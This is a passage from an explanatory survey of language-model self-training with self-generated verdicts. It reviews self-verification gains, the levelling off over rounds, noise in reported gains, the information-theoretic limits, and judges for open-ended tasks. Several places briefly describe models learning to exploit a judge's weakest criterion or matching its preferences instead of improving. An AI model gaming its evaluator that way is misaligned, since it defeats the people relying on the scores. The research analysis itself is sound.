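The model judges each of its answers several times. Training then pairs an answer it usually accepts with one it usually rejects, and raises the probability of the first relative to the second. In another version, the model revises a rejected answer, and if it accepts the revision, it is trained to prefer that to the original. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved after one round.

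| Model | Before training | Own verdicts | Own verdicts with revision | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8 | 8.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0 | 40.7 | 42.2 | 46.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5 | 51.1 | 52.8 | 53.6 |

With revision, the largest model gained 5.3 of the 6.1 points available with the answer key. The column for the model's own verdicts slightly overstates the method's gains, because it shows the best of four settings for how consistent the verdicts had to be. For the smallest model, the other three settings lowered accuracy, and nobody would know which setting to choose without an answer key.

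For the 4B model, three rounds of self-training reached 44.1%, and a second stage on puzzles with four or five people reached 44.8%. Qi and colleagues describe a persistent gap of 8 to 13 points below the 53.3% the model reached when trained with the answer key. That score took two stages of training, so the 13-point figure compares one stage of self-training with two stages that used the key. With equal numbers of stages, the gap is 5.9 points after one stage and 8.5 after two.

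The 4B model reached 53.3% when it used its own verdicts on the easier puzzles and then the key on the harder ones, but at most 48.0% with the key first and its own verdicts second. The key seems to have helped more on the harder puzzles, where a model's own verdicts are likely to be less reliable.

The gains were smaller with more varied training questions, many of which had no answer a program could check. The 4B model improved by 1.6 points on MATH500 and lost 0.2 on GSM8K.

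### Where repeated rounds level off

After each round of training, a model can judge its new answers and train again. When Song and colleagues tried this with Qwen-1.5 models on GSM8K, the generation-verification gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for large and small models. The models became more likely to solve a problem in one attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts, which suggests that they were rejecting rare right answers. Part of the first round's improvement came from learning the required answer format.

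Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, offer a mathematical account of this levelling off. Let U_s be the model's uncertainty about its ordinary answers, measured by their negative log-probability, and U_v its uncertainty about the answers it selects from several samples. The difference between them is G = U_s − U_v. The theory assumes that both uncertainties fall in proportion to how far G lies above a floor, G_∞:

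dU_s/dt = −α · k · (G − G_∞)

dU_v/dt = −β · k · (G − G_∞)

with α greater than β, so that ordinary answers catch up with selected ones. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that G shrinks exponentially towards its floor. The total fall in the uncertainty of ordinary answers is then

U_s(0) − U_s(∞) = (G(0) − G_∞) / (1 − β/α)

Suppose G starts at 0.4 and its floor is 0.1. If the selected answers never improve (β = 0), the uncertainty of ordinary answers falls by 0.3. If selected answers improve a third as fast as ordinary ones, that uncertainty falls by 0.45. So a judge that improves during training raises the limit but doesn't remove it.

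Exponential curves fitted ten rounds of training closely, but many curves that level off look roughly exponential. The theory also measures the model's uncertainty rather than its accuracy, so a model that grew more confident in wrong answers would follow the same curves. Because Sun and colleagues select the most probable answer among those with good scores, selected answers are almost bound to be less uncertain than ordinary ones. In their experiments, accuracy did rise, for example from 30.3% to 45.1% for Phi-4-mini on MATH, but they measured it on the training problems.

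They also replaced some of the selected answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. On MATH this added a further 1.2 points for Phi-4-mini and 3.4 for Llama-3.2-3B, and the timing of the replacement during training made little difference. On GSM8K, self-training had already brought both small models to about 89%, close to DeepSeek's 91%, and the outside answers changed their scores by less than a point.

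### Gains that an untrained model also shows

Some reported gains are noise. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much by putting an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B through the same evaluation as the trained models. One existing test counts a problem as newly solvable if the model fails all its attempts (here 128) before training and succeeds at least once afterwards. When the untrained model was evaluated twice, this test counted 7 of 25 AIME problems as newly solvable. Over 110 such comparisons, the average rate was 17.6%. Models trained on their own majority answers scored 36.4%, 16.7% and 19.2% in three runs, all within the range the untrained model produced.

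Xu and colleagues then used a more reliable test. They pooled 1,408 attempts per problem by the untrained model and found 22 AIME problems that it had solved at most five times. Training on solutions from a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, measurably improved the model's results on 8 to 11 of these problems in each run. Three kinds of self-training improved its results on none, one or two of them.

None of these methods used the model's own judgement, but one trained the model on its own solutions after an answer key had removed the wrong ones. It improved results on only two of the 22 problems. So even perfect judgement helps little on problems the model almost never solves, because it can only select from the solutions the model has written.

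A rise in average accuracy can also hide losses. On 1,163 problems near the limit of the model's ability, the same method raised accuracy by 5.6 points, but the model stopped reliably solving 106 of the problems. Comparisons between untrained copies of the model typically showed about 8 such losses.

Results also varied between runs of the same method. With majority answers, accuracy on AIME changed by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points in three runs. Lee and Liang's average gain of 8.4 points in mathematics is well outside that range, but many of the differences between their settings fall within it. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and training methods.

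### What "no new information" means

Song and colleagues write that such a loop adds no new information, so nobody should expect it to improve a model indefinitely. This claim has different consequences for facts and for reasoning.

A model cannot work out some facts, such as the birth year of a minor poet. If the training text gives 1873 whether she was born in 1871 or 1873, the model has the same weights in both cases. It then gives the same answers and reaches the same verdicts on them, so self-training changes it in the same way. It can't end up right in both cases, however many samples or rounds are used.

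The argument doesn't apply to mathematics in this form, because a well-posed problem already determines its answer, as 7 × 8 determines 56. The model lacks the computation needed to find that answer. Sampling and checking supply the computation, and training stores some of the result in the weights. In this way, self-training can make a model reliable at something it could previously do only some of the time.

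Computation helps only if the model's judgements distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If the model accepts wrong answers as often as right ones, filtering leaves their proportions unchanged, and if it accepts wrong answers more often, filtering makes them more common. Repeating the same judgement estimates more precisely how often the model accepts each answer, but it doesn't show which answer is right. A model therefore cannot tell a confident error from a right answer by using the judgement that produced the error.

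A very small amount of outside information can make a large difference. In the third example above, the model accepted 70% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones. Two thirds of the answers it rejected are right (0.12 out of 0.18), so training on those would work much better. You can't tell from the verdicts alone that they are the wrong way round, but you could with a small set of questions with known answers, which Song and colleagues suggest using to correct the weights.

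### Replies to the information argument

A model can judge an answer in more than one way. It might overlook an error in a proof when reading it through but notice it when working through an example. Song and colleagues found that three ways of judging the same answers agreed only weakly for Qwen-1.5-7B, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.39. Keeping only the answers that passed several of them gave better results than using a single method. Lee and Liang's three checks also beat one simple check by 3.5 points in mathematics, but used four times as many calls to the model.

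This reply is sound, and it limits the conclusion to errors that pass every check the model can make. The problem remains, though, because when two checks disagree, one of them is wrong, and the model may be unable to determine which.

Another reply is that a model can get better at hard problems without judging them correctly. Qi and colleagues trained their 4B model on puzzles with two or three people, where it was often right. Its accuracy on puzzles with six to eight people rose from 10.3% to 17.5%, compared with 21.4% when the verdicts on the same easy puzzles came from the answer key. The harder puzzles need the same kind of reasoning, so the model could become more reliable at a method it already had. Practice on easy trivia, by contrast, would not teach a model a birth year it didn't know.

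Absolute Zero, which Qi and colleagues include in their comparison, is one of the systems that seem to improve without any outside data, but it has an external verifier. It invents its own programming tasks and learns by solving them, without human examples. A program runs the code to check both the tasks and the answers.

### Tasks with no answer key

Essays, advice and conversation have no answer key, and two good responses may have little in common. A model that judges such work may favour its own style, and a model trained on those judgements may learn to match the judge's preferences rather than write better, as seems to have happened in the story-writing results.

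In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's 2022 method of judging replies against written principles, the model criticised its replies to harmful requests, revised them and was trained on the revisions. It then compared pairs of replies against the principles, and its choices supplied a reward for reinforcement learning. A principle requiring accuracy can't help a model recognise a false statement that it treats as true.

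Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, compared its own responses to open-ended requests using a list of criteria. Moonshot kept training the model as a critic on results from tasks that a program could check, so that its judgement would stay accurate as it improved. The method relies on skill carrying over from checkable tasks to open-ended ones. That is plausible for noticing a contradiction in an argument, but less so for noticing dull prose.

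*Verifier—Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a judge that changes while the system is in use, although the model's weights stay fixed. The judge is a short program that combines scores on several criteria. A language model assigns the scores and proposes new versions of the program.

To choose between versions without an answer key, the method creates comparisons in which the better response is known. It takes a response and makes a copy with one fault, such as a missing requirement, an unsupported claim or irrelevant material. If p_j is how often a judge prefers the original over copies with fault j, the judge's "driving capacity" is

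¼ · min_j (2p_j − 1)

Because the score uses the minimum, it depends only on the fault a judge handles worst. A judge that is right 95%, 95% and 55% of the time on three faults scores 0.025, while one that is right 75% of the time on all three scores 0.125. The method ranks the second judge higher, even though the first is right more often on average, because a writer could learn to exploit the fault the first judge handles worst.

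Once chosen, the judge points out one weakness in a draft, and the model revises the draft once. The revision replaces the draft only if the judge scores it clearly higher. Accepted revisions can also add general advice to a memory that the model consults on later tasks, so a mistake by the judge can affect later responses too. The method periodically proposes new judges and tests them on the same kinds of fault before one can replace the current judge.

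On six open-ended benchmarks, the method's responses won 59.0% of comparisons with direct answers from Qwen3-8B and 57.2% with those from the newer Qwen3.8-27B. A win rate of 50% would mean no difference. On three benchmarks with checkable answers, average accuracy rose from 36.1% to 38.5%. Xu and colleagues attribute most of the gain to revising the current response, with smaller contributions from selecting and updating the judge.

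The method still uses some outside information. A larger model supplies comparison responses that help to identify the criteria, and people chose the three general kinds of fault. The tests use inserted faults, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a judge's success on the tests carries over to real revisions only if these faults resemble the model's own errors.
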